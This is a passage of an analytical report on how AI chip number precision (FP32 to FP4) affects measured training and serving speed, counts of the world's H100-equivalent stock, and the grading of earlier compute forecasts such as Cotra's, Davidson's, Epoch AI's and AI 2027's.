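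Nvidia's Llama tests help to separate the causes, because they used FP8 on both chips. The GB300 was 1.35 times as fast as the GB200 in the large model and 1.18 times as fast in the small one. Its ratings do not explain this gain, but its larger memory and faster exponentials might. If the factor of 1.35 also applies to DeepSeek-V3, and the GB200 figure predates the software improvements, the gap between the two chips breaks down as:

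2.7 ≈ 1.35 (hardware) × 1.5 (software) × 1.3 (everything else)

"Everything else" could be a change of number format, since Nvidia's charts do not give the precision. It could also be further software tuning.

The figures probably make both Blackwell chips look better relative to the H800 than they are. DeepSeek used eight times as many GPUs, which had to spend more time exchanging data, and its software dates from 2024. The operation counts may also differ slightly, because the rule of thumb behind the H800's figure leaves out the core attention computation.

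On this evidence, the 8-bit rule's figure of 2.5 is a reasonable middle estimate of the gain in training. Software matters at least as much for any particular fleet. Mujtaba also reports that tuning TorchTitan, a rival to Nvidia's training software, made it run DeepSeek-V3 on a GB300 system six times as fast as it did with no optimisations.

### Why serving users depends on memory

A language model generates one token at a time, and for every token the chip must read the active parameters from memory. A GB300 can read 8 trillion 8-bit parameters a second. When serving one user, it does 2 FLOP per parameter read, or 16 teraFLOP/s, which is 0.3% of its 8-bit rating of 5,000 teraFLOP/s.

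Serving many users together is more efficient because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Here the GB300 would need about 310 users to keep its 8-bit units busy. In FP4 it reads twice as many parameters a second, but its rated speed is three times as high, so it would need about 470 users. With fewer users, memory bandwidth limits the speed, and moving from FP8 to FP4 can at best double that speed. NVFP4's scale factors reduce the maximum gain to about 1.8 times.

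Mixture-of-experts models need far more users. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, so the average parameter is used for about 3% of tokens. By the same arithmetic, keeping the 8-bit units busy would take roughly 10,000 users. Linking more GPUs lets a company pool that many users, which is a large part of the appeal of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

Memory also has to hold each user's context, the stored results for everything the model has read and written in a session. AI agents have especially long contexts. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test built from 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Most of the input had appeared earlier in the session, so a server with enough memory could reuse the stored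 results instead of recomputing them.

The test shows that a chip's arithmetic rating has little to do with how much context a server can hold in memory. A B300 has the same 8-bit speed as a B200 and 50% more memory, but a B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens of context and a B200 server for 22 million. The model's parameters take up a fixed amount of space, so if they fill half of the smaller memory, 50% more memory doubles what is left. With 384 sessions at once, the B300 server had 91% of the context it needed in its GPUs' own memory, while the B200 server had 73% with only 196 sessions.

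### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how much of a fixed agentic workload each chip can serve, in GB300-equivalents.

Holding the workload fixed matters because an operator can trade one kind of speed for another. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) lists the three quantities that Epoch AI distinguishes:

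- concurrency: requests served at once, per chip
- output speed: tokens per second for each request
- throughput: tokens per second for each chip

Throughput is roughly concurrency multiplied by output speed. A chip serving 20 requests at 50 tokens a second each has a throughput of 1,000 tokens a second. Raising concurrency to 100 might slow each request to 20 tokens a second but raise throughput to 2,000.

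Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the agentic workloads it modelled, whereas the 8-bit rule gives a multiple of 2.5. Part of the gap comes from the number of GPUs linked together. A GB300 in a 72-GPU rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server, although the silicon is the same. The B300 still has about 13 times the capacity of an H100, compared with 2.3 times by its 8-bit rating.

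In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data and calculated that agentic inference capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. The average H100-equivalent therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

The effect can be much larger for a single company's fleet. A company with a million H100s that buys 400,000 GB300s doubles its 8-bit capacity but multiplies its capacity for agents by 11, according to the index. The world's stock changed less, most likely because it already included many Blackwells at the start of the year.

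### What serving tests find

The research firm SemiAnalysis measured FP8 and FP4 serving on the same chip. Compared with well-tuned H100s running in FP8, a GB300 rack was up to 65 times as fast in FP8 and up to 100 times as fast in FP4, which makes FP4 about 1.5 times as fast as FP8. The ratio would be 3 if speed followed the GB300's dense ratings, and about 1.8 if it depended only on memory traffic. The measured ratio is approximate, because the two maximums may come from different operating conditions.

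Most of the newer chip's advantage therefore existed before any change in number format. That advantage is also far larger than Epoch AI's figure of 25, as expected for a best case. Other tests compare systems by cost or power.

| Comparison | Measure | Gain in serving | Gain in 8-bit rating per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 and H100, Epoch AI's index | modelled capacity per GPU | 25 | 2.5 |
| GB300 and H100, both in FP8, SemiAnalysis | best case | 65 | 2.5 |
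| GB300 in FP4 and H100 in FP8, SemiAnalysis | best case | 100 | 2.5 |
| B300 in FP4 and H100, Quilici and colleagues | tokens per dollar | 12 | 2.3 |

Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a similar result per megawatt for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The older chip in that test was the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory.

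Rubin may widen the gap again. Nvidia (2026) published provisional results from MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark for serving agents, using Kimi K3, a very large open model. With each user getting at least 50 tokens a second, 32 Rubins produced 41,414 tokens a second and 48 GB300s produced 2,210. Each Rubin therefore produced 28 times as many tokens a second as each GB300 (1,294 versus 46), though its 8-bit rating is only 3.5 times as high. The gain per kilowatt was smaller, at 11 times, because the Rubin system drew more power per GPU.

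In that test, the GB300s handled only 48 requests at a time, one per GPU, while the Rubins handled 1,024. With so few requests, most of the GB300s' arithmetic units were idle. A lower speed target for each user would probably have allowed more requests and narrowed the gap.

Operating conditions can change the result for a single type of system just as much. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens a second when serving 1,536 requests at once, and 804 tokens a second when serving five. Total throughput was 61 times as high under the heavier load, but each user got 32 tokens a second instead of 161, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

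Software also changes how much a chip can serve after it is bought. Nvidia told Mujtaba that it had quadrupled the GB200's throughput per megawatt on one DeepSeek model in three months. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which WEKA and Nebius got 3.7 times as many tokens from the same eight B300s by storing users' contexts on shared drives. Without the drives, 60% of the work of reading input was recomputing context the system had already processed.

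Quilici and colleagues found that, for the open model MiniMax M3, ordinary B200 and B300 servers produced more tokens per dollar than the large racks built from the same generation of chips. They attribute this to software that could not yet make full use of the racks' 72 linked GPUs.

These multiples all depend on the model, the users' habits and the state of the software, so none can replace the H100-equivalent as a fixed unit. But they all show that a count based on 8-bit ratings gives too little weight to new chips and understates growth in the number of AI agents the world's chips could run.

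### Who uses the stock

Most of the world's AI chips are not available to the companies that train the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, including both owned and rented chips.

| Developer | H100e | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
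| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 31% of the 20 million that makers had delivered, or 38% of the 16 million in operation if installation takes three months. OpenAI alone had about 11% of the operating chips.

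The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because both labs share chips with the rest of their parent companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's stock, but about half of its machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business. Meta also uses its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI thinks much of the stock outside these companies goes to smaller developers of language models, to running open models, and to AI for images, biology and robotics.

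The estimates leave out some chips that run the labs' models on other companies' cloud services. Counting the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models might add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%. All of those chips do inference, so counting them would not add to training capacity.

The leading labs' share is growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the total and keep growing at those relative rates, their share will double in two and a half years. Frontier training capacity can therefore grow faster than the chip count for a while, even if the chips and the number format stay the same.

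### From a lab's chips to a finished model

A lab uses only part of its computing power for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users. In 2024 a larger share went to R&D, but most of that went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models.

If experiments still used most of the half of OpenAI's capacity that went to research in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of the total. That is under 440,000 H100e, or about 2% of all the chips delivered. Applying the same split to all five labs gives at most 1.5 million H100e, less than 8% of the stock, though the other labs may well divide their chips differently.

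A single training run needs even fewer chips. At 40% of its 16-bit rating, an H100 does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes roughly 32,000 H100s, or one six-hundredth of the 2025 stock. The largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would occupy 160,000 H100s for 90 days, or 0.8% of the stock.

Anthropic has confirmed that many important runs are small by this standard. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a colleague of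 Kaplan's later said that the 10²⁶ limit includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

At the speed assumed above, Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could do 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days. The statement covers only most of the year's models, so the largest may have used more. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

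Confusion about precision can make an estimate too high. Outsiders often have to estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying a guess at the number of chips by the length of the run, the rated speed and the utilisation. For 25,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the 16-bit rating gives 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below Kaplan's limit, while the 8-bit rating gives 1.5 × 10²⁶, which is above it.

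In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov revised an estimate of the compute used to train the Claude Opus 4 models. Nesov had guessed that the models had about 650 billion active parameters and trained in FP8 on 120 tokens per parameter, which by the usual rule comes to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 50,000 H100s. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters, 60 tokens per parameter and BF16 arithmetic, which comes to 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 25,000 H100s. The estimate of operations fell by a factor of four but the estimate of chips by only two, because Nesov assumes that each operation takes twice as long in BF16 as in FP8.

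## Earlier forecasts compared with the stock at matching precision

Forecasters of computing power have to guess years ahead which number formats developers will use, and many don't state the format. Five forecasts from 2020 to 2025 show how much this matters: one each from Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and the AI 2027 scenario, and two from Epoch AI. Some predict how many operations a dollar will buy, while others predict the speed or number of chips, or the operations in a training run.

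### Where precision enters a forecast

Suppose a company buys 100,000 H100s at $26,000 each and trains a model that takes 10²⁶ operations. The table shows what changes if the company trains in FP8 instead of BF16, assuming 40% utilisation in BF16 and the 15% to 36% speed gain that developers have measured for FP8.

| Measure | BF16 | FP8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated FLOP/s per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ | 7.6 × 10¹⁰ | doubled |
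| Chips in H100e | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| Operations in the run | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | none |
| Length of the run | 29 days | 21–25 days | 13–26% shorter |

A forecast of FLOP per dollar can seem to come true because analysts have switched from quoting 16-bit to 8-bit performance. A forecast in H100 equivalents (H100e) is safer, since the switch also doubles the H100's rating. But it becomes ambiguous with chips such as Rubin, which gain more from 8-bit arithmetic than the H100 does, so their value in H100e depends on the format used.

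An 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation count equally toward a training total. Precision affects the total indirectly, by changing how many operations a developer can run in a given time. The total also doesn't reflect any loss of quality from lower precision. With NVFP4, it takes roughly 1.1 to 1.6 operations to do the training work of one operation at higher precision, so two runs of 10²⁶ operations at different precisions can produce models of different quality from the same design and data.

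In *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), Lennart Heim listed number format among the open questions about measuring AI hardware. Heim asked how few bits training could use and how much speed dedicated circuits would add, and warned that FLOP figures without a number format give "limited insights". Heim also listed another source of factor-of-two differences: some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two.

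### What a dollar buys

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" uses the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and when developers could afford it. The date depends on the price of computation, and Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy twice as much about every 2.5 years. According to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Cotra expected this improvement to level off after about six orders of magnitude from 2020 levels, and considered specialised hardware as one cause of the improvement.

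Both assumptions are ratios that don't specify a precision, so anyone who checks them has to use the same format at the start and the end. Starting with a 16-bit price and ending with a 4-bit one adds a factor of four, or two doublings, which is five years of the progress Cotra expected. Starting with FP32 and ending with the GB200's dense FP4 rating adds a factor of 125, which is about 17 years of expected progress and a third of the six orders of magnitude.

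Price trends from the same year differed widely by number format. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated how long the price per FLOPS would take to fall tenfold at recent rates. The last two columns convert those estimates.

| Operation counted | Time for a tenfold fall | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision (32-bit) | 17 years | 5.1 years | 3.9 times |
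| Half precision (16-bit) | 10 years | 3.0 years | 10 times |
| Half precision, multiply and add in one instruction | 5 years | 1.5 years | 100 times |

A forecaster who extended the last trend would have expected 26 times as much progress in a decade as one who extended the first.

Epoch AI has since found that, from early 2023 to the end of 2025, the performance per dollar of newly sold chips grew by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch measured performance in TPP, which is higher for the GB300 because of that chip's high 4-bit speed.

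Epoch AI puts the GB300's performance per dollar at 2.33 times the H100's, compared with 1.76 times for the GB200. The two Blackwell chips are equally fast at 8 and 16 bits, but the GB300 costs more, about $42,000 compared with $37,000 at the prices these figures imply. Without the additional 4-bit speed, the GB300's figure falls to 2.33 × 40,000 / 60,000 = 1.55, making it 12% worse value than the GB200 for a developer who trains in FP8 or BF16.

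Rating the GB300 at its 4-bit speed raises the trend, because by late 2025 more than half of the spending went to GB300s. With the GB300 at its 8-bit rating, the same kind of fit to Epoch AI's quarterly figures shows performance per dollar growing 40% a year and doubling every 2.0 years. Cotra assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years, or growth of 32% a year. Performance per dollar has therefore grown faster than Cotra assumed, but about half of the apparent difference comes from the GB300's 4-bit speed. The trend covers only three years, and Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66% includes the growth rate under either rating.

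In FP32, by contrast, price-performance fell. An H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 provides 2.6 gigaFLOP/s of ordinary FP32 speed per dollar, while a GB300, released three years later, provides 2.0, or 23% less. Epoch AI had warned in 2023 that FP32 price-performance is biased against AI chips, whose designers focus on other formats. Its FP32 trend at the time, a doubling every 2.1 years for AI chips, is close to the 2.0-year doubling that buyers got at 8 bits, but the similarity is a coincidence because the two trends measure different things.

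### A speed limit in FP32

Epoch AI's 2022 forecast predicted the speed of individual GPUs and is unusually clear about precision. It covers FP32 on a GPU's general-purpose units and excludes Tensor Cores.

The model's inputs are the size of the transistors and the number of cores (small processing units) on the chip. Epoch AI fitted the model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI then assumed that transistors cannot shrink much below 0.7 nanometres and that each core needs some minimum number of transistors. In the median forecast, GPUs reach the limit on transistor size in 2030 and the limit on cores in 2033. Speed then stays flat at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (100 to 1,000 teraFLOP/s). Epoch AI expected the plateau to begin between 2027 and 2035.

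The table compares the GB200, from 2024, with that limit.

| GB200 rating | Speed (teraFLOP/s) | Relative to the top of the predicted range | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 80 | 0.08 | still below the whole range |
| 16-bit, dense | 2,500 | 2.5 | limit broken |
| FP4, dense | 10,000 | 10 | limit broken tenfold |
| FP4, sparse | 20,000 | 20 | limit broken twentyfold |

Only the FP32 row tests the forecast, and it gives no reason to reject it. Rubin, at 130 teraFLOP/s, is the first of Nvidia's flagship training chips to reach the predicted range, and it is barely inside it. The H100 was already rated at 1,979 teraFLOP/s in FP8 when Epoch AI published the forecast, so someone who used that rating could have wrongly concluded that it had already failed.

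A figure labelled "FP32" may not be the right one to compare with the forecast. The H100's Tensor Cores reach 495 teraFLOP/s in TF32, which Epoch AI's later hardware tables list as "tensor-FP32". Nvidia lists 400 teraFLOP/s for Rubin's emulated FP32. Both numbers fall well within the predicted range, but neither is the quantity that Epoch AI forecast.

The forecast also treats a GPU as one chip, but each Blackwell GPU contains two pieces of silicon. Per piece, the GB200 does 40 teraFLOP/s in FP32, less than the H100's 67. Nvidia could therefore reach the limit by putting more silicon in each package, without improving the transistors being modeled.

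The rate of progress since the H100 depends just as much on the format:

| Format | H100, 2022 (teraFLOP/s) | Rubin, 2026 (teraFLOP/s) | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 | 130 | 1.9 | 4.2 years |
| 16-bit | 990 | 4,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 years |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8 | 1.3 years |
| 4-bit on Rubin, 8-bit on the H100 | 1,979 | 35,000 | 17.7 | 1.0 year |

If FP32 speed had kept doubling every 2.3 years, as it did historically, it would have reached 224 teraFLOP/s by 2026. Rubin's FP32 speed is 42% lower. The shortfall is only weak evidence that GPUs are approaching a physical limit, because Nvidia chose to use transistors for low-precision arithmetic rather than FP32. The 16-bit row is a better guide to how much a given amount of engineering still achieves.

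Epoch AI also converted its speed limit into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. That figure appears to leave out the price of the chip. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a GPU does 9.5 × 10²¹ operations in three years, which is about the lower number without dividing by the price. For a $10,000 GPU, the limit would be about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, a far larger change than correcting for number precision would make.

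### AI 2027's count of the world's chips

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within about three years. Its supplement on computing power, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), predicts the world's AI chip stock in H100e, using the TPP rule to convert chips to that unit.

Dean multiplies the total area of AI chips that factories will produce by the average performance per unit of area. For 2025, the forecast area is enough for 9 million chips the size of an H100, each with 1.22 times its performance, which makes 11 million H100e. Chip production grows by a factor of 1.65 a year and performance per area by 1.35, so the stock grows by a factor of about 2.25 a year.

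| End of year | AI 2027's stock | Epoch AI's count of delivered chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | about 6.7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 40–60 million if the stock grows two- to threefold |
| 2027 | 100 million | not yet known |

The actual figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that current spending suggests two- to threefold growth in a year. Li measured 2.6-fold growth in the most recent year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million H100e at the end of 2026.

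The forecast for 2025 was therefore 10% too low. Part of the gap may come from the arithmetic. Dean's stock for the end of 2023 (4 million) and production for the next two years (5 million and 11 million) add up to 20 million, but the total in the supplement is 18 million. Rounding or retired chips could explain the difference.

Dean started too high and expected growth to be too slow. Epoch AI's estimates imply sales of about 4.9 million H100e in 2024, close to Dean's 5 million, so the difference in the starting stock comes from older chips. Dean has 4 million H100e at the end of 2023, while Epoch AI's figures imply less than 2 million. Some older chips may be missing from Epoch AI's count, which begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. In 2025, buyers received about 13 million H100e instead of the 11 million Dean predicted.

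Growth before the forecast had also been faster than Dean's 2.25 times a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated it at 3.3 times a year since 2022. Dean's production figures rise by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 each year, slightly less than the 2.5 that Josh You found for sales since 2024 in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

### Matching TPP with an 8-bit count

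The comparison mixes two units, TPP and 8-bit H100e. They differ mainly for the GB300, which counts as 2.5 H100e at 8 bits and 3.8 by the legal definition of TPP. Epoch AI's spending and price figures imply that Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025. Counting the GB300s by TPP instead of at 8 bits adds 1.5 million × (3.8 − 2.5) ≈ 1.9 million H100e to the world total.

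| How the analyst counts Blackwells | World total at the end of 2025 | Relative to AI 2027's 18 million |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit or dense 8-bit | 20 million H100e | 11% higher |
| TPP, including FP4 | 22 million | 22% higher |
| Dense 4-bit, divided by the H100's 8-bit rating | 32–33 million | 1.8 times |
| Sparse 4-bit, divided by the H100's 16-bit rating | about 81 million | 4.5 times |

The 20 million in the first row is the fairer comparison for Dean's forecast, though the forecast looks good by either method. Dean's unit is TPP, which suggests using the second row, but the supplement's forecasts for individual chips are 16-bit speeds, and none includes extra performance at 4 bits.

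An analyst who relied on the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the world had passed AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2026 a year early and was close to the forecast for 2027.

Dean also leaves out weaker chips, counting only those with a TPP of at least 4,000 and at least 4 TPP per square millimetre. This excludes Nvidia's H20. Epoch AI includes the H20, but the roughly 1.5 million H20s add up to only about 0.2 million H100e.

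Whether "available" means delivered or running matters more. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, which is 11% below Dean's forecast, while the number delivered was 11% above it. If installation takes six months, 12 million were running, a third below the forecast. Makers had probably delivered 42 million H100e by September 2026. With a three-month delay, all of them would be running by December, close to Dean's forecast of 40 million.

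The scenario's own team, AI Futures Project, reached a similar verdict in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the team judged that growth in computing power was mostly on pace, even though the scenario's quantitative predictions overall were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed.

### AI 2027's forecast for Rubin

AI 2027's forecast for 2027 depends much more on precision, because it assumes that Rubin will be the standard chip. Dean projected that Rubin would reach 6 petaFLOP/s in FP16. Nvidia's published ratings are lower than that at 16 bits and much higher at 8 bits.

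| | AI 2027's projection, 16-bit | Published, 16-bit | Published, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (petaFLOP/s) | 6 | 4 | 17.5 |
| Gain over Blackwell at the same precision | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| TPP | 96,000 | 64,000 | 140,000 |
| H100e | 6.1 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| H100e relative to the projection | – | 33% lower | 46% higher |

Dean's projection of 6 petaFLOP/s for Rubin at 16-bit precision was 50% too high. The published figure of 17.5 petaFLOP/s is almost three times the projection, but it is an 8-bit speed. In TPP, which multiplies speed by bit length, the published figure is only 46% above the projection.

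Dean attributed the expected gain over Blackwell to a larger chip (1.2 times), a better manufacturing process (1.7 times) and other improvements (1.1 times). These multiply to 2.2, slightly less than the 2.4 in the forecast. None is a change in number formats. Rubin's actual gain was smaller than forecast at 16 bits and larger at 8 bits because Nvidia designed it to favour low-precision arithmetic.

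This could change the forecast of 100 million H100e. Suppose factories produce exactly the area of silicon that Dean predicts for 2027, enough for 25 million H100-sized chips, and use all of it for Rubins. Dean assumes that a Rubin has about 2.4 times the H100's area, so the factories would make 10.4 million Rubins.

| Value of a Rubin | Production in 2027 | Stock at the end of 2027, starting from 40 million |
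|---|---|---|
| 4.0 H100e (16-bit) | 42 million H100e | 82 million |
| 6.1 H100e (AI 2027's projection) | 63 million | 103 million |
| 8.8 H100e (8-bit or TPP) | 92 million | 132 million |

The same chip production could leave the stock 18% below the forecast or 32% above it, depending on the number precision used to count the chips' computing power. Under a literal reading of Dean's definition, the higher figure would be correct, because Rubin's TPP is 140,000. But a developer who trains in BF16 would have the computing power given by the lower figure.

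The result for the efficiency trend behind the forecast also depends on the precision used. Dean expected performance per area to grow by a factor of 1.35 a year. Nvidia's ratings for the H100 and Rubin give a factor of 1.19 a year at 16 bits and 1.55 at 8 bits, using Dean's estimate of the chips' areas and the supplement's three-year gap between them. Either could be called a failure of the trend, since the 16-bit rate is below Dean's forecast and the 8-bit rate is above it.

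### Operations in a training run

Davidson's 2023 model of AI "takeoff" estimates how quickly AI would go from automating some human work to automating nearly all of it. Its main quantity is effective compute, the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since a base year. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI able to do all cognitive work would take about 10³⁶ operations with the base year's algorithms.

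Effective compute measures what a run achieves, regardless of number format, so a careful user would enter 4-bit operations at a discount. At the exchange rates measured for NVFP4, a run of 10²⁷ 4-bit operations achieves as much as 6 to 9 × 10²⁶ operations at higher precision. That correction is tiny compared with the other quantities in the model. The largest run that Epoch AI had estimated, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, is more than nine orders of magnitude below Davidson's requirement, and better algorithms have to close much of that gap. Even a fourfold error from precision would be only 0.6 of an order of magnitude.

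In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study, Epoch AI predicted that developers would be able to do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. Unlike the other forecasts, this one includes a change of format as a separate factor. Epoch AI expected a run in 2030 to get 24 times as many operations out of each watt of power capacity as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did:

24 = 4 (more efficient chips) × 3 (a longer run) × 2 (FP8 instead of 16-bit)

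The last factor assumes that developers get the full rated speedup. They have measured gains of 15% to 36%, which would reduce the 24 to between 14 and 16. If power is the limit and the rest of the forecast holds, the largest possible run falls from 2 × 10²⁹ to about 1.2–1.4 × 10²⁹ operations. Software could still improve enough by 2030 to close that gap.

The same study used 16-bit ratings to estimate how many H100e each large technology company owned. The two choices are compatible because companies in early 2024 mostly trained in 16 bits. But a reader who took both the company estimates and the 2030 forecast from the study would be using figures at two different precisions.

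Turning a forecast of chips into a training total also requires a precision. Dean expects each of the two or three largest developers to have 15 to 20 million H100e at the end of 2027, and assumes 40% utilisation. If a company used 15 million H100e for nothing else, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would take:

- 390 days in BF16, at 40% of the 16-bit rating
- 195 days in FP8, if utilisation stayed at 40% of the 8-bit rating
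- 290 to 340 days in FP8, with the gains that developers have measured

An analyst who used the 8-bit rating without lowering the utilisation would expect the model about six months too early if the company trained it in BF16, or three to five months too early if it used a typical FP8 run.

Companies rarely disclose training totals, so forecasts of them are difficult to check. AI Futures Project thought the size of the largest training run might be the only part of AI 2027's computing forecast that was behind schedule. In February 2026, its best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, but it described its uncertainty as extremely wide.

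### Should a change of format count as hardware progress?

A forecaster who correctly expected AI chips to improve by using fewer bits could object to all of these matched comparisons, because restating the result in 16-bit operations removes that improvement.

The history of FP32 supports this. Epoch AI calculated in 2023 that the extra speed of lower-precision formats was worth three to nine years of ordinary FP32 progress. For a single chip, the calculation is:

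years of FP32 progress = 2.3 × log₂(speed in the new format / FP32 speed)

An H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as in FP32, so the formula gives 9 years. Developers have been able to use that speed because BF16 became the standard format for training. Leaving that speed out of the comparison would imply that buyers of AI chips have been getting worse value since 2022, which would be an absurd description of AI hardware. Some of the factor of 15 comes from Tensor Cores, but developers get to use them mainly by giving up FP32.

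The case is weaker for FP4. A GB200's dense FP4 rating is 125 times its FP32 speed, which the formula converts to 16 years of progress, far more than developers have gained. Suppose someone predicted in 2022 that chips would soon train models ten times as fast as the H100, partly by using fewer bits. The fastest measured speed for DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s is only 4.8 times DeepSeek's own on H800s, even with much better software. The prediction would still seem correct if judged by ratings, because the GB300's FP4 rating is 15 times the H100's 16-bit rating.

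Credit for lower precision should therefore depend on measured training speed, after allowing for any extra operations that a low-precision run needs. By that standard, BF16 gets credit for nearly all of its rated gain over FP32 in matrix multiplication, while FP8 gets 15% to 36% over BF16 instead of the rated 100%. For a very large model on a GB300, NVFP4 gets 9% to 53% over FP8 instead of the rated 200%. Heim similarly recommended in 2021 that analysts base trends on the speed of real workloads instead of peak FLOP/s.

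It also matters whether the forecaster predicted the change in precision. Epoch AI deserves credit for including FP8 in its 2024 study, though it expected too much from the format. Cotra's allowance for specialised hardware is broad enough to include some gain from lower precision. Dean mentions only silicon and manufacturing when explaining Rubin's speed. If Rubin's 8-bit speed pushes the 2027 stock past 100 million H100e, the total will be right partly for a reason that was not in the forecast.

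Forecasters also risk counting the benefit of fewer bits twice if they extend a trend fitted to past chips at their best available precision and then add a factor for FP4. That trend already includes the moves from 32 bits to 16 and from 16 to 8. It is also unlikely to last. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and 1. If each doubled the speed, they would add a factor of four, but nobody has shown that developers could train leading models at those precisions. Nvidia can still shift more of a chip's area to low-precision circuits, as it did with Rubin, but it can't do so indefinitely.

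A forecast is easiest to judge if it separates the two sources of progress, as Epoch AI's 2024 study does. The fairest way to judge the others is to match the precision first, then add the measured gain from any format change separately. The table takes the first step, matching the precision. Its last column shows how much a reader would overstate the result by using the wrong rating or taking a rated speedup at face value.

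| Forecast | Quantity and unit | Precision | Realised value at matching precision | Possible overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | FLOP per dollar, doubling every 2.5 years | none attached | doubling every 2.0 years since 2023, at 8 bits | 4 times, if the start is 16-bit and the end 4-bit |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | speed of one GPU, limit of 100–1,000 teraFLOP/s | FP32 without Tensor Cores | 80 for the GB200, 130 for Rubin | for the GB200, 31 times with dense 16-bit and 125 with dense FP4 |
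| Davidson, 2023 | effective FLOP in a training run, about 10³⁶ required | none attached | largest estimated run 5 × 10²⁶, before adjusting for algorithms | 1.1–1.6 times, if 4-bit operations count in full |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | FLOP in a training run, 2 × 10²⁹ possible by 2030 | FP8 | not yet due; FP8 gain so far 1.15–1.36 instead of 2 | 1.5–1.7 times |
| Dean, 2025: stock | 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 | TPP, with 16-bit chip projections | 20 million delivered | 1.6 times with dense FP4, 4 times with sparse FP4 over the H100's 16-bit rating |
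| Dean, 2025: Rubin | 6 petaFLOP/s per GPU | FP16 | 4 petaFLOP/s | 4.4 times with the 8-bit rating |
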